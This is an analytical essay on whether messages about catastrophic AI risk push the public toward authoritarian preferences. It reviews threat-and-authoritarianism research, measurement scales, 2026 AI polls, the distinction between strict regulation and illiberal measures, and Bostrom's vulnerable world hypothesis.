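# Does fear of catastrophic AI make the public favour authoritarian government?

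## The claim and the terms needed to test it

An AI-risk message is any communication saying that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe, up to human extinction. Scientists, campaigners and the heads of some AI companies send such messages, and many other people share their worry. In *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University poll, 73% of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

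Political psychologists have long linked threat to authoritarian preferences, meaning support for rule with fewer checks, fewer political rights or less tolerance of dissent. Most of their evidence concerns dangers such as terrorism, crime and disease. Some critics of AI-risk messages expect fear of AI to have the same effect. If they are right, even a truthful warning can do political harm, and the person giving it should know that. Otherwise, their argument is a poor reason to keep quiet.

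A writer in New Humanist, a British magazine, warned in late 2025 that fear can "harden law into tyranny" as democracies reach for emergency powers. The writer added that in a future panic, AI experts might dismiss judicial review and expiry clauses as luxuries because nobody can appeal against extinction. Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded the surveillance and data company Palantir, makes a more theological argument. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, describes an essay in which Thiel and Sam Wolfe picture the Antichrist as an administrator who cites existential risk to justify sweeping authority, with AI safety researchers unwittingly helping him. Lichtenberg notes that this figure closely resembles the people who want to regulate Thiel's investments. The resemblance bears on Thiel's motive but doesn't settle whether his claim is true.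 His argument also doesn't depend on public opinion, since a ruler could gather power through treaties and regulators while most voters paid no attention, whereas the claim about public fear requires voters to change their minds.

### Four premises

Spelled out, the claim about public fear is a chain:

1. AI-risk messages raise fear.
2. Fear of large threats raises authoritarian preferences.
3. AI resembles the threats on which premise 2 rests.
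4. Public preferences affect what governments do.

People who hear that AI could kill everyone might feel little fear, perhaps because the danger seems remote. The message might still change their beliefs and the policies they support, but research on frightened citizens would then be a poor guide to those changes.

The claim depends on fear of large threats increasing authoritarian preferences. People could be very afraid of AI and want only safety tests. There is some evidence that fear does more than this. *Anxiety in Democratic Life*, part of a book on public health, immigration, terrorism and climate change, reports that political anxiety raised support for protective and "potentially anti-democratic" policies. Anxiety also prompted people to learn about the problem.

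It is hard to establish that AI resembles older threats. A terrorist is a person, often from a group the public can name, and a pandemic gives people a reason to follow health officials. An AI system that escapes control has no nationality or religion, and a company built it. *The Association Between Threat and Politics Depends on the Type of Threat*, an analysis of a long-running international poll, the World Values Survey, compared threats including war, neighbourhood crime, unemployment, hunger and government surveillance, and found no single link between threat and politics that held for all of them. If AI turns out to be unlike the threats in past research, the claim could still be true, but the evidence for it would have to come from experiments with AI-risk messages.

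If governments ignore what the public thinks about AI, a rise in authoritarian preferences would be unpleasant but fairly harmless. Liberty could still be at risk, because officials can take powers that nobody asked for.

Even when every link in the chain holds, modest effects can produce a very small overall effect, because their sizes multiply. Researchers usually express effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers spread around the average. Suppose, for illustration, that a message raises fear by 0.3 standard deviations, and that each standard deviation of fear raises authoritarian preferences by 0.2 standard deviations. Through fear, the message would then raise authoritarian preferences by 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the middle of the population to roughly the 52nd percentile.

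### Threat, perceived risk, fear, anxiety and anger

The word "fear" in the first two premises covers several things. A threat is the danger itself, such as a river about to flood. Perceived risk is a judgment of how likely and how bad the flood would be, and an insurer can judge it to be very high without feeling afraid. Threat salience is how much someone is thinking about the danger at a given moment. A person may believe for years that AI is dangerous but rarely think about it.

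Fear, anxiety and anger also differ. Renström and Bäck (2021), in *Emotions during the Covid‐19 pandemic*, treat fear as a fast, short-lived reaction to a clear danger to oneself. Anxiety lasts longer and concerns something uncertain or ill-defined. Anger comes from perceived unfairness and pushes people toward confrontation. For example, a driver whose brakes fail feels fear. A patient waiting a week for test results feels anxiety, and may feel anger on learning that the laboratory lost the sample.

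These distinctions matter because the emotions are linked to different political demands. Renström and Bäck gave 1,072 people invented news articles about the pandemic in Sweden. Some articles were about people who flouted the health agency's recommendations, and others were about the virus and the overstretched hospitals. Fear and anger predicted support for restrictions to limit the spread, while anxiety predicted support for economic policies instead. By these definitions, a possible AI catastrophe, uncertain in form and date, seems more likely to cause anxiety than fear, so results about fear may not apply to it.

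Many people also judge a danger to be serious without feeling much fear. *Threat, Anxiety, and Support of Antiterrorism Policies* (Huddy, Feldman and colleagues, 2005) draws on telephone interviews with 1,549 Americans between October 2001 and March 2002. Of these, 86% were very or somewhat concerned about another attack on the country, but only 31% had felt scared sometimes or very often. The minority with high anxiety, which here includes fear and worry, supported military action less and approved less of President Bush. People who perceived a high threat without much anxiety tended to back the administration's policies at home and abroad.

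In the months after the September 11 attacks, far more people were concerned than frightened. Polls about AI also mostly ask about concern, so a figure like 73% shows how many people take the danger seriously but gives little idea of how many are afraid.

### How researchers measure authoritarian preferences

The best-known instrument is the right-wing authoritarianism (RWA) scale, which the psychologist Bob Altemeyer developed. It gives a single score that combines submission to authority, aggression on its behalf, and conventionalism, or attachment to traditional norms. Bizumic and Duckitt (2018), in *Investigating Right Wing Authoritarianism With a Very Short Authoritarianism Scale*, report that the usual version has 30 items, a newer related scale has 36, and their own short form has six. Respondents mark how far they agree with each statement. One item from the 36-item scale reads "It's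 great that many young people today are prepared to defy authority", and agreeing with it lowers the score. Designers word half the items this way so that someone who agrees with everything doesn't score as an authoritarian.

An RWA score is an awkward measure of support for authoritarian government, because another of the 36 items is about preserving traditional values and moral standards. A warning about AI could raise readers' scores by making them nostalgic for life before smartphones, without changing their views on courts and elections.

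An authoritarian predisposition is a lasting tendency to value conformity and obedience over individual autonomy. Researchers often measure it by asking which qualities matter more in a child, such as obedience or self-reliance. These questions are attractive because they avoid politics, but Bizumic and Duckitt argue that they don't measure authoritarian aggression at all and that the answers correlate weakly with one another. Because people already have the predisposition when they encounter a warning about AI, measuring it is useful for studying who reacts, but much less useful for detecting a change in what people want from government.

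The "strong leader" question comes closer to that. Pew Research Center (2024) asked people in 24 countries about rule by a strong leader who can decide "without interference from parliament or the courts". In the median country, 26% were open to the idea, and 31% favoured either that or military rule. But respondents may have a particular leader in mind. The AmericasBarometer, a survey series across the Americas, asks about having a strong leader "even if the leader bends the rules to get things done". Good Authority's *More Republicans now support "strong leaders" who "bend the rules"* (2026) reports that Republican support for this rose by about 34 points, to 58%, between the 2023 survey under President Biden and the 2025 survey under President Trump. Worry about AI has grown over the same years, so anyone comparing the two trends could easily attribute a partisan change to fear of AI.

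Researchers also ask about trade-offs between liberty and security, such as whether the police should be able to read private messages without a warrant if that would help to stop an attack. These questions are concrete and force people to give something up. But someone who would accept such a search may still oppose cancelling an election, so the answers show more about what people would tolerate for a purpose than about what kind of government they want. In another method, people choose between whole candidates or policies, using an experimental design described below.

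### What a correlation can show

Much of the evidence consists of correlations. The correlation coefficient *r* summarises how closely two measurements move together, from −1 (one falls in exact proportion as the other rises) through 0 (no straight-line relationship) to +1 (both rise in exact proportion). If fear and authoritarian preference correlate at *r* = 0.2, we would predict that people one standard deviation above average in fear are, on average, 0.2 standard deviations above average in authoritarian preference. Squaring *r* gives the share of the variation the two have in common, here 4%.

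Bizumic and Duckitt's six-item measure correlated at 0.94 with the 18-item scale they drew it from, at about 0.5 with nationalism in a British sample, and at 0.24 with support for Donald Trump in an American sample during the 2016 campaign. Its correlation with "constructive" patriotism, which allows criticism of one's country, was −0.01.

The largest study of individuals on threat and authoritarian preferences is correlational. In *Authoritarianism and Threat in 59 Nations* (2026), Lucian Gideon Conway of Grove City College analysed 84,677 people's answers to the World Values Survey. Dolan (2025) explains in *Fear predicts authoritarian attitudes across cultures, with conservatives most affected* that Conway combined more than 20 questions into an index of threat. The questions covered going without food or medicine, neighbourhood crime, voter intimidation, and worries about war, terrorism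 or unemployment. As the outcome, Conway measured support for rule by a strongman, by the military, and by experts who decide without public input. Conway and colleagues had used a similar measure in an earlier paper, *Is the myth of left-wing authoritarianism itself a myth?*, because it covers overriding normal government and leaves out left-wing and right-wing positions.

People who reported more threat were more likely to support autocratic rule, in Western and non-Western countries and on both the left and the right. Conway's models controlled for age, gender, education, income and ideology. The link was stronger in Western countries and on the right, whereas the recent growth in worry about AI has been on the left. In YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, concern among American liberals rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while concern among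 conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%.

None of this establishes that threat produces authoritarian preferences. Dolan says that a single round of surveys cannot prove it, and that people who already favour authoritarian government may be quicker to see the world as threatening. *Authoritarianism Beyond Disposition* (Schnelle, Baier and colleagues, 2021) supports this second possibility, reviewing experimental evidence that people with high authoritarianism scores overestimate the threats around them. Something else may also cause both the sense of threat and the authoritarian preferences. For example, where the state works badly, residents may have more crime to report and less patience with parliament, and calming their fears would not improve parliament's reputation. Statistical controls remove only the outside causes that researchers measured.

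The 59-country study has a different limitation as evidence about AI. Conway measured the hardships and worries that people reported, but did not separately measure fear as an emotion. The dangers covered were mostly ones close to people's everyday lives, and they did not include human extinction caused by AI.

### How experiments get at cause

A survey experiment tests for cause and effect by randomly assigning respondents to read different information and comparing their answers. In a large enough sample, random assignment makes the groups similar in temperament, politics and other traits, so a later difference in their answers can be attributed to what they read.

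*Experimentally induced changes in authoritarian submission as a response to threat* (Winter, Riordan and colleagues, 2023) is a typical case. The researchers recruited 301 Americans online and randomly assigned each to read a short text about COVID-19, domestic terrorism or neither. The two threat texts came with alarming news clippings. Participants answered half of a 36-item authoritarianism scale before reading and the other half afterwards. Submission to authority rose among readers of either threat text, compared with the neutral group. Aggression did not change, and conventionalism rose only after the terrorism text.

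The result is much better evidence than a correlation, but with about 100 people in each group it is not strong. People given the neutral text read that COVID-19 was coming under control and that the risks were falling daily. The comparison is therefore partly between alarm and reassurance, which would tend to exaggerate the effect of alarm. Participants gave their second set of answers within the same 15-minute survey, so the study did not measure whether the change lasted.

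Experimenters sometimes report effects as *r* too. With two groups of equal size, *r* = 0.1 means the group averages differ by about 0.2 standard deviations.

Renström and Bäck's experiment randomly assigned the articles people read, but it could not randomly assign how afraid they felt. The link between their fear and their support for restrictions is therefore still a correlation, and may not be causal. An AI-risk message might likewise raise authoritarian preferences by making readers angry at AI companies or by giving them information, rather than by frightening them.

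In a conjoint experiment, respondents repeatedly choose between two options, each a new bundle of randomly drawn features. Because the features vary independently, the researcher can estimate how much each one raises or lowers an option's chance of being chosen. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used this method in seven countries, including China, India and the United States, to learn which features people want in the governance of AI.

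The same design works with imaginary candidates for office. One candidate might share the respondent's party and tax policy but promise to ignore court rulings. The votes candidates lose by making that promise show how much voters value the courts. Showing half the sample an AI-risk message beforehand would test whether the warning makes voters value the courts less.

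## How strict regulation differs from authoritarian rule, and which the public asks for

A government can regulate an industry heavily without becoming less democratic. Drug regulators keep medicines off the market for years while companies test them, and aviation authorities ground whole fleets after a crash. Such rules cost money, and people die when a useful drug arrives late. But voters can still remove the government that made the rules, journalists can criticise them, and companies can go to court over decisions they think are unlawful.

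Measures like these are intrusive, meaning that they impose a burden but leave core political rights intact. Illiberal measures restrict those rights, for instance by postponing an election, censoring the press or imprisoning people without a fair trial. Fear of AI makes the public favour authoritarian government only if it makes people want illiberal measures. If warnings only make people want stricter rules for AI companies, the critics who expect authoritarianism are wrong, though they may still dislike the rules.

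### A test for AI policies

Two tests distinguish strict regulation from authoritarian rule in most cases. A measure that removes elections, courts, press freedom, protest or the legislature's control of the executive is illiberal, even if it is popular or temporary. The test for other measures is whether voters, legislators or judges can reverse them by ordinary means. A power that nobody can withdraw may outlast the danger that justified it, and officials can turn it to other uses.

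Whether a measure is authoritarian also depends on how the government adopts it. A one-year halt to AI development would be intrusive even if parliament voted for it, but a president who ordered the halt after parliament had rejected it would also be overriding the legislature, whatever the merits of halting.

A rule's severity does not determine whether it is illiberal. A total ban on AI development would change far more lives than a rule letting police hold a few data-centre protesters without trial, yet only the detention rule is illiberal. A libertarian might reply that the freedom to build and trade is as basic as the freedom to protest. That is a reasonable ethical position, but authoritarian preferences, as defined here, concern checks on rulers, political rights and dissent, and someone can want to ban a product while still supporting all three. Researchers tested during the pandemic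 whether ordinary people draw the line in the same place.

### Hard cases

Licensing would require developers to get permission before training or releasing a frontier model, one of the most capable AI systems of its time. A licensing system with criteria set in law and a right to appeal against refusals is intrusive, but it becomes illiberal if officials can attach political conditions. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, in which 21% of American adults had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue in the midterm elections. A licence that dictated what a model may tell them about the government would restrict political information, much as a licence to print newspapers can.

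A pause on development could do a lot of harm by delaying whatever good the next models might do. But it takes away nobody's vote or right of appeal, and a legislature can end it at any time. Enforcement is more likely to threaten liberty. Inspectors can check a few companies with enormous data centres without entering anyone's home, but a pause that covered every hobbyist with a graphics card would require much more intrusive inspections.

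Developers train frontier models on many thousands of specialised chips, so a government could make manufacturers record who buys them, or build in a function that reports where each chip is. Such tracking is intrusive and resembles a register of aircraft or explosives. A later parliament could abolish the register of buyers but couldn't easily remove the reporting function from chips already sold. If ordinary laptops came to contain the same chips, the records would also cover the people who own them.

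A government might want the power to block a dangerous AI model. If officials must first persuade a judge, the courts keep their role, but blocking the model takes longer. Blocking it without a court order can also be compatible with liberal government. Food-safety agencies, for example, can order contaminated products off the shelves immediately, and the company argues its case afterwards. The power becomes illiberal when no judge can review the decision at any stage, or when the government can withhold its evidence from the reviewing judge.

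Whether secret inspection of private computers is authoritarian also depends on the courts. A wiretap is useless if the suspect knows about it, so democracies let police search secretly when a judge has approved the search beforehand. If police need no warrant and never tell anyone afterwards, people can't challenge the searches, even though the courts remain open. The searches could also expose journalists' sources and opposition parties' plans. Voters would struggle to reverse a programme they knew nothing about, so secret inspection without warrants or later disclosure fails both parts of the test.

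A ban on publishing research restricts speech directly, so it is illiberal by default. Its defenders can argue that a government can lift the ban later, whereas publishing the design of a weapon can't be undone. In 1979 the US government persuaded a judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, and dropped the case when similar information appeared elsewhere. That order covered one article, and the magazine could contest it. An order against releasing one model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, might be tolerable if it were equally narrow and open to challenge. A general ban on AI research papers would be much worse, because it would also suppress evidence that a model is dangerous or that the government has exaggerated the danger.

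### The vulnerable world hypothesis

An argument might persuade some people to accept illiberal measures. The best-known one is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white, for beneficial technologies, or grey, for mixed ones. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back.

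Bostrom illustrates a black ball by imagining a different history of nuclear physics. A real atomic bomb requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult to produce. In his version, anyone could have made a comparable weapon at home from glass, metal and a battery. Governments could hardly have banned those materials, and a few people among billions would have used the weapon.

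The argument has four steps:

1. If technological development continues, humanity will at some point reach capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely by default. Bostrom sets the threshold at the death of 15% of the world's population, or a loss of more than half of world output lasting over a decade.
2. "By default" means under present conditions. States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing what almost everyone condemns. No authority can reliably make states cooperate on the gravest problems. Human motives also vary so much that some people would cause mass destruction even at great cost to themselves.
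3. Civilisation will therefore probably survive only if it leaves those conditions far enough behind.
4. Holding back dangerous technologies or changing human motives is unlikely to be enough in general. What remains is far more effective preventive policing and global governance.

The first three steps make up the hypothesis, and the fourth leads to policy. As an extreme illustration, Bostrom describes a world in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones while AI systems watch the recordings for forbidden activity. That arrangement fails the test above because it would constantly search everyone without suspicion and end confidential journalism and private political organising. The surveillance would also have to be permanent, because the vulnerability would be. Bostrom doesn't recommend building it, leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, and acknowledges that a despot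 could use the same system.

Critics can attack the first step by arguing that nobody has yet invented a "black ball", a technology that destroys civilisation by default, and that defences tend to improve along with weapons. This is somewhat reassuring, but past inventions are fairly weak evidence about future ones. The timing is also uncertain. If the black ball is two centuries away, people will suffer the abuses of a surveillance state built now for two centuries before it helps anyone. A government might build the system and leave it switched off, but then the population's safety depends on nobody turning it on.

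A more serious problem is that measures meant to prevent a catastrophe could cause one of comparable size. The economist Bryan Caplan, in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), argued that a world government would make lasting totalitarianism more likely, partly because it would leave no freer countries for its subjects to compare with their own. Preventive policing also does little about dangers that come from the state itself, because a government that can watch every citizen can still build the kind of weapon the policing is meant to prevent.

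For AI, the fourth step looks weakest. In the home-made bomb example, surveillance has to cover everyone because everyone has the materials. Training a frontier model takes a huge quantity of chips and electricity, so a government can concentrate on a few companies, using licences, inspections and a register of chips. All of those can be intrusive without being authoritarian. The case for watching individuals would be stronger if cheaper training methods or stolen copies of models put dangerous capabilities on ordinary computers. Someone who accepts Bostrom's hypothesis could therefore support strict regulation now partly to avoid mass surveillance later.

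### Being persuaded and being frightened

Two people might both support warrantless inspection of private computers, one persuaded by Bostrom's argument and the other frightened by a news report about AI. Both would give the same answer to a single survey question, but a longer interview should show three differences between them.

Someone persuaded by the argument should change their mind if a premise turns out to be false. For example, if an engineer showed them that tracking chips would catch every dangerous project, they would no longer have a reason to support inspecting laptops. They should also support only measures that reduce the risk from AI, whereas fear, according to the theory that threat breeds authoritarianism, could lead people to demand longer prison sentences or fewer immigrants. Fear also passes quickly, by the definition given earlier, while a person can hold a conclusion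 for as long as they believe its premises.

People mix the two, and a frightened person may look for an argument to justify what they already want. But the difference affects how to read the evidence. After the September 11 attacks, Americans who backed the Bush administration's policies tended to see a high threat without feeling much anxiety. If AI works the same way, warnings could increase support for illiberal measures without increasing fear, and an experiment that measured only fear would miss the effect. Calming people down would then do little to reduce that support, though a convincing reply to step four might do more.

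### What people asked for in the polls of 2026

Most Americans were worried about catastrophic AI, as the claim requires. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 73% were concerned about human survival, with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that about two-thirds of the 2,064 adults in a mid-September poll for *Politico* saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, including 17% who called it "almost certain" and 20% who called it "significant".

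Most people also wanted AI developers to slow down. In the AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults, 64% said AI was developing too fast (76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans), and 8% said too slowly. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published the same month, found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and that the public wanted to slow development without stopping it.

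Other pollsters asked about more specific policies. A University of Maryland survey asked about requiring AI programs that make decisions to pass a government test for legal violations, bias and security flaws before use. The AP-NORC poll asked what the government's priorities should be, and Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports the result on human control. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reports an August survey that asked about strict regulation. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), from a technology-policy think tank in Washington, included a question about emergency laws. The table classifies the answers by the test above.

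| What respondents favoured | Share | Source | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent safety standards, even if they slow development | 86% | Quinnipiac University Poll | Intrusive |
| A government test before use | 79% | University of Maryland | Intrusive |
| Pausing development to reduce risks | 48% | The Express Tribune | Intrusive |
| Stopping powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety | 30% | Quinnipiac University Poll | Intrusive |
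| Government making human control of AI a high priority | About 80% | Fortune | A goal, with no measure attached |
| Strict regulation | 62% of Democrats, 57% of Republicans | Rutgers | Probably intrusive, but unspecified |
| Emergency laws to make AI companies comply | 35% | ITIF | Illiberal if courts or legislators lose their say |

The result on safety standards is the most informative, because the question named a drawback and only 9% were opposed. "Human control" is much vaguer. One respondent might picture an engineer with an off switch, and another a general. "Guardrails" is also vague, though 91% told the Quinnipiac University Poll that it was important for the country to establish them.

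Support for a halt depends heavily on which other options pollsters offer. *Politico*'s pollsters asked people to choose between a pause and continued development, and 48% chose the pause while 31% wanted to continue. The Quinnipiac University Poll gave respondents four options, and 47% chose slowing down while 30% chose stopping. Many of the people who back a pause when the alternative is continued development would probably accept a slowdown.

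People also want things that have little to do with catastrophe. In Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026), 1,000 adults could choose any number of seven policies. The most popular, chosen by 39.9%, was to tax AI companies and data centres and pay every American a dividend. Only 8.7% wanted policymakers to do nothing. Slightly under half of the AP-NORC sample thought competing with China was highly important.

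Some poll answers suggest that the public wants more democracy. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a September poll of 1,502 registered voters in which supporters of both parties said that the American public, rather than billionaires in Silicon Valley, should decide AI's future. The wording probably favoured that answer, since few voters of any party are likely to side with billionaires, and the poll was commissioned by an organisation founded by Alex Bores, a politician whom the AI industry had campaigned against. AI also ranked last among 13 issues that these voters said they cared about. Still, 71% of respondents in Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) preferred candidates who support stricter AI guardrails, and choosing between candidates is an ordinary democratic way to get a policy.

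### Distrust of companies and of government

In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 45% had none at all. In an earlier poll by CBS News (2026), from May, 78% of those who answered said AI companies and developers were trying to encourage AI's use to "Give themselves more power", though 71% said they were trying to encourage its use for scientific and medical advances.

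Distrust of big technology companies has grown relative to distrust of government. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* found 52% of voters more worried about big technology companies and 47% more worried about big government, compared with 35% and 58% in 2019. A public that fears these companies more than the government might give the government more power.

Many people also lack confidence in how officials handle AI. Fortune reports that 67% disapprove of President Trump's handling of it, and Labow reports that 39% of adults trusted neither party to handle it well. In CBS News's May poll, 67% thought government policy would probably or certainly not ensure that AI is used appropriately.

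This distrust could make people either less or more willing to accept authoritarian rule. People who think the president is handling AI badly have a reason to deny him emergency powers over it. But a would-be strongman appeals to contempt for both parties, and someone who has given up on Congress may be glad to see it bypassed. Of the questions in these polls, the one about independent safety standards comes closest to distinguishing the two attitudes. The 86% in favour backed outside checks on powerful companies, which suggests that many distrustful people still want rules and inspectors, but it doesn't show how they feel about checks on the government.

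### The missing illiberal option

The poll questions about catastrophic risk covered standards, tests, pauses and priorities. None offered an illiberal option, such as allowing the government to close an AI company without judicial review, ban protests at data centres, or postpone an election during an AI emergency. The polls therefore can't rule out public demand for such measures. People who wanted them would probably have chosen "strict regulation".

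The emergency-laws question in the ITIF survey, published in February, comes closest to asking about authoritarian rule, and 45% opposed such laws while 35% supported them. Republicans supported them by 54% to 29%, and Democrats opposed them by 57% to 28%. But the survey was about the government's use of AI, such as in weapons and surveillance, so someone could support emergency laws because they wanted the military to have AI, without fearing it. The partisan gap may also reflect who was president. In the same survey, 67% said that companies have a responsibility to limit how customers use their products even if the government disagrees, and 70% agreed that using AI to monitor Americans without a warrant violates the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches. The Fourth Amendment question was about what the law forbids, so some of those who agreed might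 still want the monitoring in a crisis.

### How many Americans already favour a strong leader

Journalists sometimes report that about a third of Americans put a strong leader above democracy. The figure comes from *Support for authoritarianism and use of force* (Wintemute, Crawford and colleagues, 2026), which describes a survey of 8,248 adults conducted between 23 May and 13 June 2025. In the survey, 15.0% agreed strongly or very strongly with a statement that ranked a strong leader above democracy in importance for the country. Another 17.5% somewhat agreed, for a total of 32.5%.

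The possible answers were "do not agree", "somewhat agree", "strongly agree" and "very strongly agree". Three of the four express agreement and none is neutral, so some lukewarm respondents probably chose "somewhat agree". The 15% is a safer estimate of firm support. In the same survey, 88% said it was very or extremely important for the country to remain a democracy, so some people must have endorsed both ideas. Wintemute and colleagues consider support for authoritarianism the most plausible reading of the strong-leader item but did not validate it.

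More concrete statements got somewhat less support. Suspending Congress for a few years so that a strong leader could "clean up the mess made by politicians in Washington" drew strong agreement from 11.6% and some agreement from 16.0%. Arresting journalists whose stories criticise the government or the president drew strong agreement from 6.2% and some agreement from 10.4%. Both measures are clearly illiberal, and about one American in six at least somewhat agreed with arresting the journalists. Pollsters who left such options out of AI surveys because they assumed nobody would choose them were mistaken.

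Wintemute and colleagues found little change in agreement with the authoritarian statements between 2022 and 2025. Liberals' worry about AI had begun to grow by then, so the flat trend is weak evidence against a large effect. The sharp rise among Republicans in the AmericasBarometer may partly reflect its milder questions, which were about bending rules rather than giving up democracy. All of these surveys took place more than a year before the warnings of autumn 2026.

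Many people would both fear AI and favour a strong leader even if the fear had no effect on their politics. Since 73% of adults are concerned about human survival and 32.5% are at least somewhat in favour of a strong leader, about 24% would hold both attitudes if the two were unrelated (0.73 × 0.325 ≈ 0.24). Even the smallest possible overlap would be 5.5% (73 + 32.5 − 100). A journalist could therefore easily find worried people who would like to suspend Congress, but interviewing them would not show whether the worry came first. A survey that asked the same people both questions could show whether the overlap is larger than 24%.

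## Why fear might make people favour authoritarian rule

Psychologists have proposed several ways in which a threat could make people favour authoritarian rule. They disagree about whose preferences change and which kinds of threat change them, so their theories lead to different predictions about AI.

### The authoritarian dynamic

According to the theory of the authoritarian dynamic, threat activates an authoritarian predisposition that only some people have. People who value obedience and conformity may hold much the same political views as everyone else while life seems orderly, but when they sense that the order is failing, they start to demand that the authorities suppress dissent and difference.

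Feldman and Stenner (1997), in *Perceived Threat and Authoritarianism*, tested this idea on individuals, whereas much of the earlier research used data on whole societies. They found no evidence that perceived threat to society had a direct effect. Perceived threat mattered only in combination with an authoritarian predisposition.

Karen Stenner's 2005 book *The Authoritarian Dynamic* narrowed the kind of threat to normative threat, a sense that shared values or trusted leadership are breaking down. Philomather's *Authoritarianism in America*, a repost of an essay by Stenner and the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, gives the theory as a formula in which intolerance equals predisposition multiplied by normative threat. A bitter feud between party leaders can be a normative threat even though it puts nobody in danger, whereas a burglar threatens a household but not the nation's values.

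A slightly fuller equation makes it easier to compare this theory with its rivals:

support = *a* + *bP* + *cT* + *dPT*

Here "support" is how much someone favours authoritarian policies, *P* is their predisposition and *T* is the threat they perceive, both running from 0 to 1. The number *a* is the support of someone who has no predisposition and perceives no threat, and *b* is how much that support differs for someone with a full predisposition. Raising *T* from 0 to 1 changes a person's support by *c* + *dP*. If *d* is positive, threat has a larger effect on people with a stronger predisposition.

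Suppose, with invented numbers, that support runs from 0 to 100 and that *a* = 20, *b* = 10, *c* = 0 and *d* = 30. Someone with no predisposition stays at 20 at any level of threat. Someone with a full predisposition is at 20 + 10 = 30 with no threat and rises to 20 + 10 + 30 = 60 under full threat.

The theory predicts that a warning about AI would harden the views only of people who already value conformity, and only if they took it as a sign that leaders or shared values were failing. The prospect of extinction alone would not have this effect.

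### The opposite pattern after September 11

Hetherington and Suhay (2011), in *Authoritarianism, Threat, and Americans’ Support for the War on Terror*, found almost the reverse in two national surveys. Americans who scored low in authoritarianism became more hawkish and less supportive of civil liberties when they perceived a threat from terrorism. Those who scored high did not, because they tended to hold such views anyway.

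In *Threat and Authoritarianism*, Hetherington and Weiler (2009) had already argued that other scholars misunderstood the relationship. They agreed that the effect of authoritarianism depends on how threatened people feel, but argued that highly authoritarian people are always alert to threats, and that a grave danger makes everyone else think more like them. In the equation, this makes *b* and *c* positive and *d* negative. The table compares the two theories, using *a* = 20, *b* = 40, *c* = 30 and *d* = −30 for Hetherington and Weiler's.

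| Theory (all numbers invented) | Predisposition | Support when calm | Support under threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authoritarian dynamic | None (*P* = 0) | 20 | 20 |
| Authoritarian dynamic | Middling (*P* = 0.5) | 25 | 40 |
| Authoritarian dynamic | Full (*P* = 1) | 30 | 60 |
| Hetherington and colleagues | None (*P* = 0) | 20 | 50 |
| Hetherington and colleagues | Middling (*P* = 0.5) | 40 | 55 |
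| Hetherington and colleagues | Full (*P* = 1) | 60 | 60 |

In both examples, the middling person's score rises by 15 points. Researchers could not tell the theories apart from the average change alone, so they need to measure people's predisposition before showing anyone a warning.

Hetherington's pattern is arguably the more dangerous for a democracy, because a government that wanted emergency powers would win over some of the people who normally object to them. But part of the pattern could come from the survey questions. Someone who already chooses the strictest answer available can't choose a stricter one after an attack, so they would seem unaffected even if their views had hardened.

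The growth in worry about AI since 2023 has been among American liberals, who tend to score lower in authoritarianism than conservatives. The authoritarian dynamic predicts that they are unlikely to respond by demanding authoritarian rule, but if Hetherington and Suhay's finding extends to AI, they are the people most likely to shift towards supporting it.

### Two kinds of threat in the 2017 British election

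Different kinds of threat could produce both patterns. *What Are You Afraid of?* (Stevens and Banducci, 2022) proposes that normative threat affects people who are high in authoritarianism, while personal threat affects people who are low in it. Personal threat means danger to one's own life, health or livelihood.

A terrorist attack can make people fear for their safety, doubt their leaders, or both. The September 11 attacks gave Americans reason to fear for their safety but little reason to think their leaders were failing. Republicans and Democrats in Congress sang "God Bless America" together, and trust in government rose. British politicians were much less united in 2017, when a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena during a general election campaign. The Labour leader, Jeremy Corbyn, linked that spring's attacks to foreign policy and cuts to police funding, and newspapers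 condemned him over past relationships with groups such as the Irish Republican Army.

During the campaign, the British Election Study interviewed a different random group of about 1,000 people each day, so Stevens and Banducci could compare people who answered before the bombing with those who answered after it. They took it as a sign of personal threat if someone named terrorism as the country's most important issue. The share who named terrorism or a related issue, such as security, rose from 12% to 33%. For normative threat, they measured how far people placed themselves from the two main parties and their leaders on a left–right scale. They measured predisposition with child-rearing questions that the same people had answered months earlier.

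The bombing made terrorism more salient for everyone, especially people high in authoritarianism. It also raised normative threat in that group by about a third of a standard deviation. The table shows the estimated difference in attitudes between people who perceived low and high levels of each threat. Each attitude is scored from 0 to 1, and a positive number means a more conservative answer.

| Attitude | Terrorist threat, low authoritarianism | Terrorist threat, high authoritarianism | Normative threat, low authoritarianism | Normative threat, high authoritarianism |
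|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left–right position | +0.05 | +0.01 | −0.11 | +0.09 |
| Feeling British more than European | +0.10 | +0.01 | −0.05 | +0.13 |
| Controlling immigration before trade access | +0.18 | +0.10 | −0.03 | +0.07 |
| Keeping nuclear submarines | +0.09 | −0.01 | −0.12 | +0.05 |

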